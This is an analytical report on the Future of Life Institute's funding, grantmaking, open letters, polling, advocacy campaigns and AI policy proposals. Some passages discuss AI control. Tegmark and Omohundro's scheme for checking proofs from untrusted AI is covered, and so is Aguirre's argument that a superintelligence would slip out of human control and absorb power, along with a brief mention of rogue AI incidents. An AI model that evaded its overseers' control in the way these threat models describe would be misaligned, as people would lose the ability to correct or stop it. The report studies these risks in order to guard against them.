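# The Future of Life Institute: campaigns, grantmaking and AI policy advocacy

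## The organisation, its money and its grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. It focuses mostly on advanced artificial intelligence, but its mission also covers nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Five people founded it in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, later a research scientist at DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a postdoctoral researcher at Tufts University. Their first event was a panel discussion at MIT on the benefits and risks of future technology, moderated by the actor Alan Alda.

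FLI is concerned with existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation could recover. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI worries that people could lose control of such systems, or that a few people could use them to gain power over everyone else.

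According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page, the board still consists of the five founders. Tegmark is chair, Aguirre is president and chief executive, and Chita-Tegmark, who is married to Tegmark, is secretary. Aguirre also holds a physics chair at Santa Cruz and created the forecasting site Metaculus, according to FLI's *Anthony Aguirre* page. The board and internal teams decide FLI's policy positions. According to FLI's *Finances* page, no donor except Tallinn can influence those positions, and FLI does not accept donations from Big Tech or from companies trying to build AGI. The donation policy does not cover personal ties. Krakovna has worked at DeepMind, and Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, companies whose safety practices FLI now grades.

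### Where the money came from

In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which collects the institute's tax returns, shows that FLI received contributions of $2.1 million in 2015 and about $13 million from all donors between 2014 and 2019, so Musk seems to have paid in instalments or partly through some other account. Other funders gave much less. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* grant list has four general-support grants for 2017 to 2020, each between $100,000 and $250,000, and EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry puts Open Philanthropy's total at $1.9 million. FLI was small in those years. It reported no salaries through 2020, when it spent $468,809.

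In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent an enormous number of tokens, unasked, to Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin gave many of them away, and FLI's share had a nominal value of $665.8 million. Nobody could sell that many thinly traded tokens at the quoted price, and FLI reported a $123.6 million loss on asset sales that year. If the loss was all on the tokens, subtracting it from their nominal value leaves about $542 million, which is reasonably close to Buterin's later figure of about $500 million cashed out. FLI's net assets rose from $2.4 million to $537.1 million over the year.

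A year later it had $11.6 million. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement*, which covers 2022 as well, its investments lost $150.8 million and it made grants of $372.7 million. The largest grant on public lists went to an organisation that FLI's own founders had just set up. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* profile, compiled from tax returns, has $162,587,667 going to establish the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora dates this to 2025, which can't be right: Lightcone's first return, for 2022, shows exactly the same sum coming in from related organisations, as the nonprofit-data site Siviq reproduces it. (The foundation has nothing to do with Lightcone Infrastructure, the group that runs the web forum LessWrong.)

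Lightcone holds at least a good part of what remains of Buterin's money. FLI received only $21,898 in new donations in 2022, and nearly everything it owned at the start of that year came from his token gift, so it had no other source for the $162.6 million it paid Lightcone. Lightcone ended 2022 with $147.7 million in assets.

Another $25 million of FLI's 2022 grants went to the Future of Life Foundation, which matches the $25,035,877 in 2022 revenue that Cause IQ lists for the foundation. Of the remaining $185 million or so, Kindora lists at most $13 million in grants that could belong to that year. One possible explanation is that Kindora lists only American recipients, while US charities report foreign grants on a separate schedule. FLI has a related grantmaker in Geneva that could have received the missing money, but this is a guess.

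### The related organisations

Together, Lightcone's 2022 return and FLI's 2025 accounts identify about a dozen organisations with overlapping boards. The table gives the main ones, with grant figures from Kindora's profiles of FLI and the Lightcone Foundation.

| Organisation | What it does | Money between it and the others |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | Holds assets and makes grants | $162.6 million from FLI in 2022; $45.2 million to FLI in 2025 |
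| Future of Life Foundation | Sets up new organisations | $25.0 million from FLI |
| Future of Life Institute Europe | Makes grants from Geneva | Not known |
| Improve the News Foundation | Offers free access to news it regards as unbiased | $8.3 million from FLI, $8.0 million from Lightcone |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Works on making AI beneficial | $1.9 million from Lightcone |
| Civil Liberties Foundation | Furthers civil liberties | $40,000 from Lightcone |
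| Wise Ancestors | Conserves biodiversity | $1.1 million from FLI towards its launch, then $169,000 |
| Windfall Trust | Studies policy responses to AI's economic effects | Began as a project inside FLI in 2024 |

In 2022, four of FLI's five directors made up the entire board of Lightcone, FLI's main donor, so for most purposes the same people run both organisations. This protects FLI from outside pressure, since no external funder can threaten to withdraw. It also removes a check that most charities face, because FLI doesn't have to persuade anyone else that its work is worth funding.

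FLI's legal form lets it lobby, within limits, even though nearly all its money comes from one donor. A US charity funded by one donor would normally count as a private foundation and pay a penalty tax on lobbying. FLI avoids that status by being a "supporting organisation", a charity that exists to support another one. Both FLI and Lightcone name the Future of Life Foundation as the charity they support.

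### The 2025 accounts

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) described its field as extremely under-resourced and saw "tremendous opportunity" for more grantmaking. FLI's grantmaking increased in 2025. The figures below come from FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 and its *Audited Financial Statements* for the two earlier years. The audited figure for 2024 replaces the unaudited "$17 million" on FLI's website.

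| Spending, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Contracts and awards | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Total, including smaller items | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

FLI's spending on marketing tripled in a year, and an advertising campaign followed in 2026. Grants grew even faster, so marketing's share of the budget rose only from about 11% to 12.5%, and most of the money still went to grants.

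Lightcone supplied 99% of FLI's 2025 revenue, giving $45,197,838 while all other donors together gave $36,821. FLI ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, about five weeks of spending at the 2025 rate, so it depends on further grants from Lightcone. How long Lightcone can keep funding FLI is harder to judge. Kindora lists Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million, which would cover a little under four years of grants to FLI at the 2025 level, not counting investment gains or Lightcone's grants to others.

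In 2025, FLI also paid one board member $470,826 through payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees. Aguirre's salary the year before was $474,839, and Tegmark received $457,840 from related organisations and nothing from FLI.

### What the grants have paid for

FLI's first grant round, in 2015, is still its best known. Soon after publishing its open letter on research priorities, FLI divided about $7 million, mostly from Musk, among 37 projects. Hardly any academic funding for AI safety existed at the time. A second round in 2018 gave about $2 million to ten projects specifically on AGI safety.

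Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley did some of the most influential work with FLI support. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot as two players who share a goal that only the person knows. The robot is rewarded for serving a goal it is unsure of, so it has a reason to watch the person and learn. The group proved that the person usually does better to teach the robot, for instance by exaggerating the most informative parts of a task, than to simply perform the task well for the robot to copy. The work is theoretical and relies on the robot having a decent model of how people behave, but it gave researchers a precise way to describe a machine that defers to people because it is uncertain what they want.

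*To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020), funded by the 2018 grant round, presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which each developer chooses between working safely and cutting corners to move faster. If the prize can be won soon, those who cut corners win, and at some levels of risk this harms society, which is the standard case for regulation. But when the risk is low enough that everybody benefits from speed, regulating everyone makes things worse. That result is awkward for a funder that later campaigned for a general pause, and FLI's funding of the work reflects well on the grant programme.

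In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million programme funded by Buterin, including the Vitalik Buterin fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs working on AI existential safety. It has since added doctoral fellowships in US–China AI governance, a call for work on how to stop AI from concentrating power, and $15,000 awards for designs of global institutions to govern AI.

The 2025 accounts give only a total for grants, but FLI's 2024 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, lists the recipients. The largest grant was $2,470,096 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passed it on to several projects, including the AI policy group Encode, the journalism funder Tarbell and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received $1.5 million, and the Federation of American Scientists received $750,000 to study how AI affects global risk.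 A $365,000 grant supported collaboration with Russell's centre at Berkeley. FLI also paid a contractor, Mithril Security, $1,452,708 for research and development on "compute security", or securing the hardware that runs AI.

FLI gave $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2021, out of the $13.4 million it awarded that year according to Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* page. Lightcone has given the same foundation at least $20.75 million since then. It said the first $10 million went into a donor-advised fund, from which the donor recommends grants. Such funds don't have to report their payments separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of this money reached technical research.

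There is also little evidence of whether the programmes worked. Individual papers have been influential, but papers that credit FLI usually credit other funders too. Open Philanthropy repeatedly renewed its grants to FLI, which is weak evidence that an experienced grantmaker thought it worth supporting at a modest level.

Outside AI, FLI gives the most attention to nuclear war. In 2024 it gave $619,861 for university research into the consequences of nuclear war, on top of a share of the community foundation grant. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes an open letter against nuclear escalation that seven Nobel laureates signed. Biological risk is nearly absent from the 2024 list, where the closest item is biodiversity conservation. It features more in the Future of Life Award, which honours people whose service to humanity went under-recognised. The first winner, in 2017, was Vasili Arkhipov,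 the Soviet officer who refused to approve a nuclear torpedo launch in 1962. Later winners include Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, and Viktor Zhdanov and William Foege, who helped to eradicate smallpox. Eight people won in 2022 for work on nuclear winter. FLI also ran a Worldbuilding Contest, which asked teams to imagine a plausible and hopeful 2045 in which AGI exists. In 2024 it paid the Foresight Institute $247,000 to turn worldbuilding into a course and toolbox.

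### The Nya Dagbladet offer

FLI's most damaging episode as a grantmaker was its offer of $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. FLI never paid the money, but the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported the offer in January 2023. Tegmark responded that FLI had learned of the newspaper's positions only during due diligence, a few months after making the offer, and had then revoked it immediately.

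The two accounts agree that FLI made the offer and later withdrew it. If FLI's version is right, its checks worked, but it made the promise before completing them. That order is strange, especially for a newspaper, since anyone could have learned its politics by reading it.

### Musk's influence

Expo called FLI "Elon Musk-funded" in a headline, and the description has persisted. When FLI published its pause letter in March 2023, Reuters described the Musk Foundation as its main funder, citing the EU's transparency register. The tax returns make this look badly out of date. FLI's total donations in 2022 came to less than $22,000. Donors outside the related organisations gave $86,620 in total in 2024 and less than half of that in 2025. Unless Musk's money reaches FLI through Lightcone, and nothing public suggests that it does, he has not been a significant funder for years. He could still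 have influence without funding FLI, since he signed the pause letter and FLI benefited from the publicity.

OpenAI has pursued the same suspicion in court. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the company, then fighting a lawsuit from Musk, had subpoenaed FLI and several other nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. FLI called the subpoena retaliation for its calls for AI oversight.

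### Buterin's objection

In March 2026 Buterin, whose gift funds FLI, objected that it had moved away from the broad agenda on existential risks that it had at the time of the gift, and towards political advocacy. Aguirre replied by pointing to FLI's technical work. Buterin can only try to persuade FLI, because the gift was unconditional and, according to FLI's finances page, he has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

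Buterin seems to be more right than wrong on the facts. In 2024 FLI spent $8.9 million on grants and prizes, $3.9 million on education and outreach, and $3.0 million on policy research and advocacy. Outreach and policy made up 44% of this programme spending, and some of the grants also went to advocacy groups. FLI reported no salaries in 2020 but had 29 employees by 2024. Buterin's own gift paid for the change. However, the nuclear research continues, the fellowships are technical, and Mithril's contract was larger than all but two of the 2024 grants. Whether the shift was a mistake is a separate question. If AGI is close and companies won't slow down on their own, a dollar spent on changing the law could plausibly do more than a dollar spent on another fellowship whose holder graduates in five years. Someone who expects slower progress, or who distrusts governments with control over AI,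 has good reason to side with Buterin.

Tegmark has proposed a technical programme of the kind Aguirre had in mind in his reply. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), he and Steve Omohundro argue that people should run powerful AI only where a mathematical proof guarantees that it meets a written specification. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. They therefore propose letting an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program obeys the rules, then using a small, simple checker to accept or reject the proof. Nobody would need to trust the AI or understand how it found the answer. They also want to extend this to hardware, with chips that will not run code without a valid proof.

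This is sound for software with a clear specification, and proofs of that kind already exist. A proof can establish, for example, that a program never writes outside its own memory. Proving claims about the physical world is harder. To prove that a program never harms anyone, someone would first have to define harm mathematically and accurately model the people and surroundings the program affects, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model. Tegmark and Omohundro's narrower applications, such as secure chips and tamper-proof limits on what a machine may do, require much less of this work.

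## Open letters, declarations and advertising

FLI is much better known for its public statements than for its grants, and it has made most of those statements in roughly the same way. A small group drafts a text, often around a private meeting. The text has to be short and fairly general, because every added detail gives some possible signatory a reason to refuse. FLI then recruits prominent signatories, sends the text to journalists under embargo, and lets anyone sign once the news is out. This gets a lot of attention for little money, but it means the signatories often agree on less than the headline suggests.

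FLI's use of open letters goes back to January 2015, when it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to a private conference in Puerto Rico. There it circulated a letter asking for research on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable, with a longer list of research questions attached. Few people could object to this request, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed. Musk also pledged money that month, which soon allowed FLI to pay people to work on the questions.

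Two years later FLI held another private conference, at Asilomar in California, where it sought agreement on principles for AI. The organisers collected candidates from existing reports on AI, attendees discussed and revised them, and FLI kept only those that at least 90% of attendees supported. Under the 23 that remained, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because experts don't agree on any, and systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict control measures. The 90% rule made the list credible, but it also made it unlikely that any principle would require a company at the conference to stop doing something. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, in a resolution with no legal force.

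### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. FLI's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit. OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and FLI said that point had come.

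FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. Somebody posted the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people added false names before FLI had a proper way to check them. Fortune (2023) initially counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the chief executives of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later reached 31,810.

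The signatories wanted different things. Musk said he feared for humanity's survival, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more worried about AI-generated propaganda. Bengio explicitly endorsed a six-month pause. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, signed even though he didn't think such a pause was the best idea. The number of signatures is therefore decent evidence that many informed people were worried, but much weaker evidence that they supported the pause.

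FLI's letter calling for an AI pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper's authors objected strongly. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell, one of the authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people don't have. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

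FLI replied that it cared about present harms too, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. The reply is fair about the letter's contents, which included calls for watermarking and for companies to be liable for harm, but it doesn't answer the complaint about emphasis. A newspaper reader in March 2023 would have learned much more about a possible loss of control than about biased software. The accusation of hype now looks weaker than that complaint, because AI has since become far more capable than GPT-4.

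Other critics thought a pause was unenforceable. The business writer Josh Bernoff called the letter purely symbolic and expected an international agreement to take about a decade. Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. FLI reasonably answered that a limit could apply to the amount of computation used in a training run, and that very few companies could exceed it. FLI also argued that six months wasn't long enough for foreign competitors to catch up. But it admitted that the governance work it wanted would take longer, and a pause long enough for that work would have raised the problem of competitors again.

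No pause followed. Musk had predicted that the leading developers would ignore the letter, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

Calls to slow down eventually came from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposes a general pause but proposes letting governments block risky training, which is close to FLI's 2023 fallback proposal.

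There isn't much evidence that the pause letter led to this. The immediate worry in 2026 was AI that helps build its successors, and people inside the companies could see that happening for themselves. FLI may have made it a little easier to ask for a slowdown without sounding eccentric.

### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 FLI tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which had a narrower target and no time limit. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The ban would not cover ordinary AI products.

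The signatories were politically much more diverse than in 2023. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, they included five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, also signed. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, according to a Future of Life Institute (FLI) newsletter. The highest published count is 134,015, on FLI's website. A copy of the statement's own site shows 71,390, probably because the two pages date from different times.

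FLI released a poll at the same time. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasised that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe and controllable, and that only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

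The 64% combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The 5% is a bit misleading. FLI presents it as support for the status quo, but respondents could also choose development "through normal business processes", which arguably better describes what companies are doing. The two options together got 16%.

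Few respondents probably had a settled view on superhuman AI beforehand, so the pollster gave them a description. It mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Respondents also rated lists of benefits and dangers, including human extinction. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, they did this before giving their overall view. The description was fairly balanced, and majorities called most of the benefits good reasons to develop the technology. Still, the poll measures how people react to a page of information about superintelligence, and their views might be different after a year of political argument.

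The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a later survey of 1,007 likely voters, suggests that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. That ban would stop much more than superintelligence, so these questions don't directly test FLI's proposal. Eighty-two percent also agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Most Americans seem to like FLI's condition, and many would probably accept strict regulation as a way of meeting it.

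The policy analyst Dean Ball and others complained that FLI hadn't said how a prohibition would work. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to develop the details. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that people first need to know how many others object to building superintelligence under present conditions, and that this doesn't require a specific policy. By November 2025 a group of researchers had drafted an international agreement to implement such a prohibition, which is some evidence for Alexander's view.

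FLI does not say who would decide when to lift the ban or how much scientific consensus would be enough. At Asilomar it required agreement from 90% of attendees, but it had also chosen the attendees. Choosing a world panel would be harder, because researchers at AI companies would have money at stake, but excluding them would lose many of the people who know the systems best. AI researchers disagree so much about the risks that a strict standard could make the ban permanent, while a loose one might let a government appoint a sympathetic committee. Public buy-in has the same problem, since 30% of Americans already say "never". Respondents to FLI's poll most often chose international scientific organisations to determine how to develop advanced AI, which hints at who the public would trust.

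### Control Inversion and the race with China

FLI's fullest argument for the prohibition is Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), which defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre argues that people couldn't keep this control over a superintelligence, and that it would therefore absorb power instead of granting it to its builders.

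Aguirre's main illustration is a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. During one eight-hour night, the company gets through 400 hours of work. By the time the executive has read a report, it is long out of date. Even well-meaning employees will start to work around the boss, because waiting for approval would ruin the business. Aguirre adds that a superintelligence might not mean well, in which case control becomes a contest against a faster and better strategist. Competition between companies makes this worse by rewarding those who delegate the most. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, found the analogy "quite persuasive" in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025).

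If Aguirre is right, the usual argument for racing China fails, because the race would only determine which country introduced an uncontrollable power into the world.

I'd be too quick to stop there, however, would be the reply of a defender of racing, who has at least two ways out.

A state might hope to build a superintelligence that shares its values, and so get what it wants without being in control. Aguirre treats control and alignment as separate questions, so his argument doesn't fully exclude this option, but the state would be risking the country's future on values that nobody could correct afterwards. A state could also aim for AI just short of superintelligence, which might be very powerful and still controllable. Aguirre thinks progress from AGI to superintelligence would be too fast for anyone to stop safely partway. Someone who expects slower progress has good reason to find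 the argument less convincing.

After the Superintelligence Statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) answers this objection with game theory. Aguirre and another FLI employee are among its co-authors. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or pause. Four situations can arise, depending mainly on how bad the states think losing control would be, how far apart they are in the race, and how much the winner gains.

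| Situation | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe looks so bad that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will cheat |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The laggard sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe |

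A simplified calculation shows how the threshold works. A safe win is worth 1, a loss 0 and catastrophe −C, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, as in the model. If two evenly matched states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, and this guarantees that it finishes first, its expected value is 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is the worse choice once C is above about 2.3, so a government only has to see catastrophe as a bit more than twice as bad as victory is good. That's not demanding if catastrophe means extinction. But the calculation assumes that the rival pauses. If the rival races anyway, pausing gives up the win and removes only part of the danger.

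Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. They expect it to grow as governments come to fear losing control, and cite FLI's own letters and polling among their evidence that this is happening. Raising that fear among people in power is probably the best account of what the statements are for. In the model, however, states are also more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible. An FLI campaign that convinces leaders it is both dangerous and close could therefore increase both their support for a moratorium and their inclination to race.

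Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. None of them works for FLI, though Dung also co-wrote the game theory paper. They add that the United States could lose the race, and that fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war. Both dangers would remain even if Aguirre were wrong about control. They think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Alibaba's plans are weak evidence against this, since they are one company's investments and don't establish the government's intentions.

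### The turn to mass politics

In 2026 FLI started to address voters directly, the kind of political campaigning that Buterin objected to. It brought religious, labour, conservative and progressive groups to New Orleans to ratify a text that they had drafted over several workshops. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. The declaration has 33 principles under five headings: human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, protection of the human experience, personal agency and freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. Some principles are quite specific, such as those calling for labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives in certain cases of serious harm.

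The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists organisations ranging from Progressive Democrats of America to the Congress of Christian Leaders, including the American Federation of Teachers, a large teachers' union. By September more than a million people had signed the Declaration. FLI later gathered over 650 leaders and advocates in Washington for a one-day Pro-Human Assembly, according to its *Communications* page. The Declaration would still prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe, but it also addresses children, jobs and corporate power. The critics of 2023 had asked for more attention to harms of this kind.

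In February, FLI launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). One 60-second advertisement praises the hands that built America, and another tells viewers that machines can't raise children (Combs, *Protect what's human*). These appeals differ greatly from Aguirre's argument about control. They are probably more effective politically, since people already worry about their jobs and children, but the people they persuade may not support a ban on superintelligence.

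FLI also pays online creators, through its Digital Media Accelerator, to make material about AI. It has run a podcast since 2015, and Aguirre was the guest on a December 2026 episode, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*.

FLI's $8 million campaign budget is more than it spent on all its marketing in 2025, but modest by the standards of the midterm elections. By July, super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, had put $43.3 million into congressional races over AI, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The largest industry group, Leading the Future, had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). It used $8.2 million of that, slightly more than FLI's whole campaign budget, to oppose one New York candidate, Alex Bores. (Hashim and Irwin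 write for Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI.) The comparison isn't exact, because FLI is a charity and can't support or oppose candidates.

Two days after the November elections, Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, declared in *Statement* (2026) that "the pro-human movement is winning". He said that voters had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took money from Silicon Valley, but he named no races and gave no figures.

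Some evidence supports him. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Ron Conway, a major donor, reportedly regretted contributing. In Michigan, where FLI had advertised, the Democratic Senate nominee Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI. Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same state AI law and later endorsed aggressive federal regulation.

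The claim about Silicon Valley money is harder to accept. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the pro-regulation side, and political committees linked to that group had spent $16.6 million on congressional races by July. Much of the money behind candidates who wanted stricter rules therefore came from an AI company. The election results also don't show that voters chose anyone because of AI, since people can favour regulation and still vote on prices or immigration. Kleinman is right that opposing AI regulation became riskier for politicians in 2026, but FLI's advertisements were a small part of what happened that year, which also included rogue AI incidents, rising public anxiety and much larger spending by others.

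## Lobbying for AI laws and a treaty on autonomous weapons

Lobbying requires more detailed proposals than an open letter, because officials need something they could write into law. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) two fullest sets of proposals are *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The first came out three weeks after the pause letter and was for governments that wanted to act whether or not the companies paused. The second goes much further. Aguirre presents it as personal opinion, compatible with FLI's positions but not one of them.

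| | *Policymaking in the Pause* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Risk assessment before a company gets large amounts of it | Reporting above one threshold, prohibition above a higher one |
| Strict liability | Developers of general-purpose AI and of AI for critical functions | Developers of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous all at once |
| Approval | Outside auditors certify risky systems before release | Governments approve the most capable systems before training and again before release |
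| Purpose | Let regulation catch up | Prevent AGI and superintelligence until people decide otherwise |

In 2023, FLI also called for national AI agencies, hidden marks in models so that developers could trace leaked copies, and laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves. It wanted any national AI laboratory to devote a quarter of its resources to safety. Many AI policy experts already supported most of these proposals.

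### Limits on computing power

Aguirre measures computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Companies would report any system that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Governments would prohibit systems above 10²⁷ FLOP in total or 10²⁰ per second. The cap on the total limits how capable a system can become, and the speed cap limits how far it can outpace people. By Aguirre's rough hardware figures, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the speed cap, and they would take almost four months to reach the cap on the total.

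The count includes all earlier computation that could have affected the system's output. If a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, it has to add the computation used to train the large model to the small one's total. Otherwise companies could get around the cap with a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's answers.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies make advanced chips. Chips could be built to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. A regulator could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply must come from nearby. Under his plan, the United States would first halt larger training runs on national security grounds, then negotiate with China and others to set up an agency like the International Atomic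 Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

The cap's main technical weakness is that AI developers keep getting more out of the same computation. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most advanced AI, after three years 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what had originally taken about 1.6 × 10²⁸. To keep capabilities level, the agency would have to lower the cap to about 6 × 10²⁵. Aguirre acknowledges the problem and would let the agency adjust the number, but repeatedly tightening a limit on some of the world's richest companies would take far more political support than enforcing a fixed one. No system had reached 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre wrote. Training runs were growing severalfold each year, so the largest systems of late 2026 have probably passed it, and adopting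 the original number now could mean withdrawing products already on sale.

The liability rules could work sooner because courts already exist. Under strict liability, an injured person would only have to show that a company's product caused the harm, not that the company was careless, as ordinary negligence law requires. American law already applies strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Aguirre would also make liability "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would divide the cost among themselves. Developers could return to the ordinary rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably safe. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. This proposal covers fewer systems than FLI's 2023 proposal and has harsher penalties.

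Much of the essay has since become FLI's official position. In a September 2026 statement for FLI, Aguirre called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities and bar companies that don't comply from its market. The numerical caps are not among these demands.

### The EU AI Act

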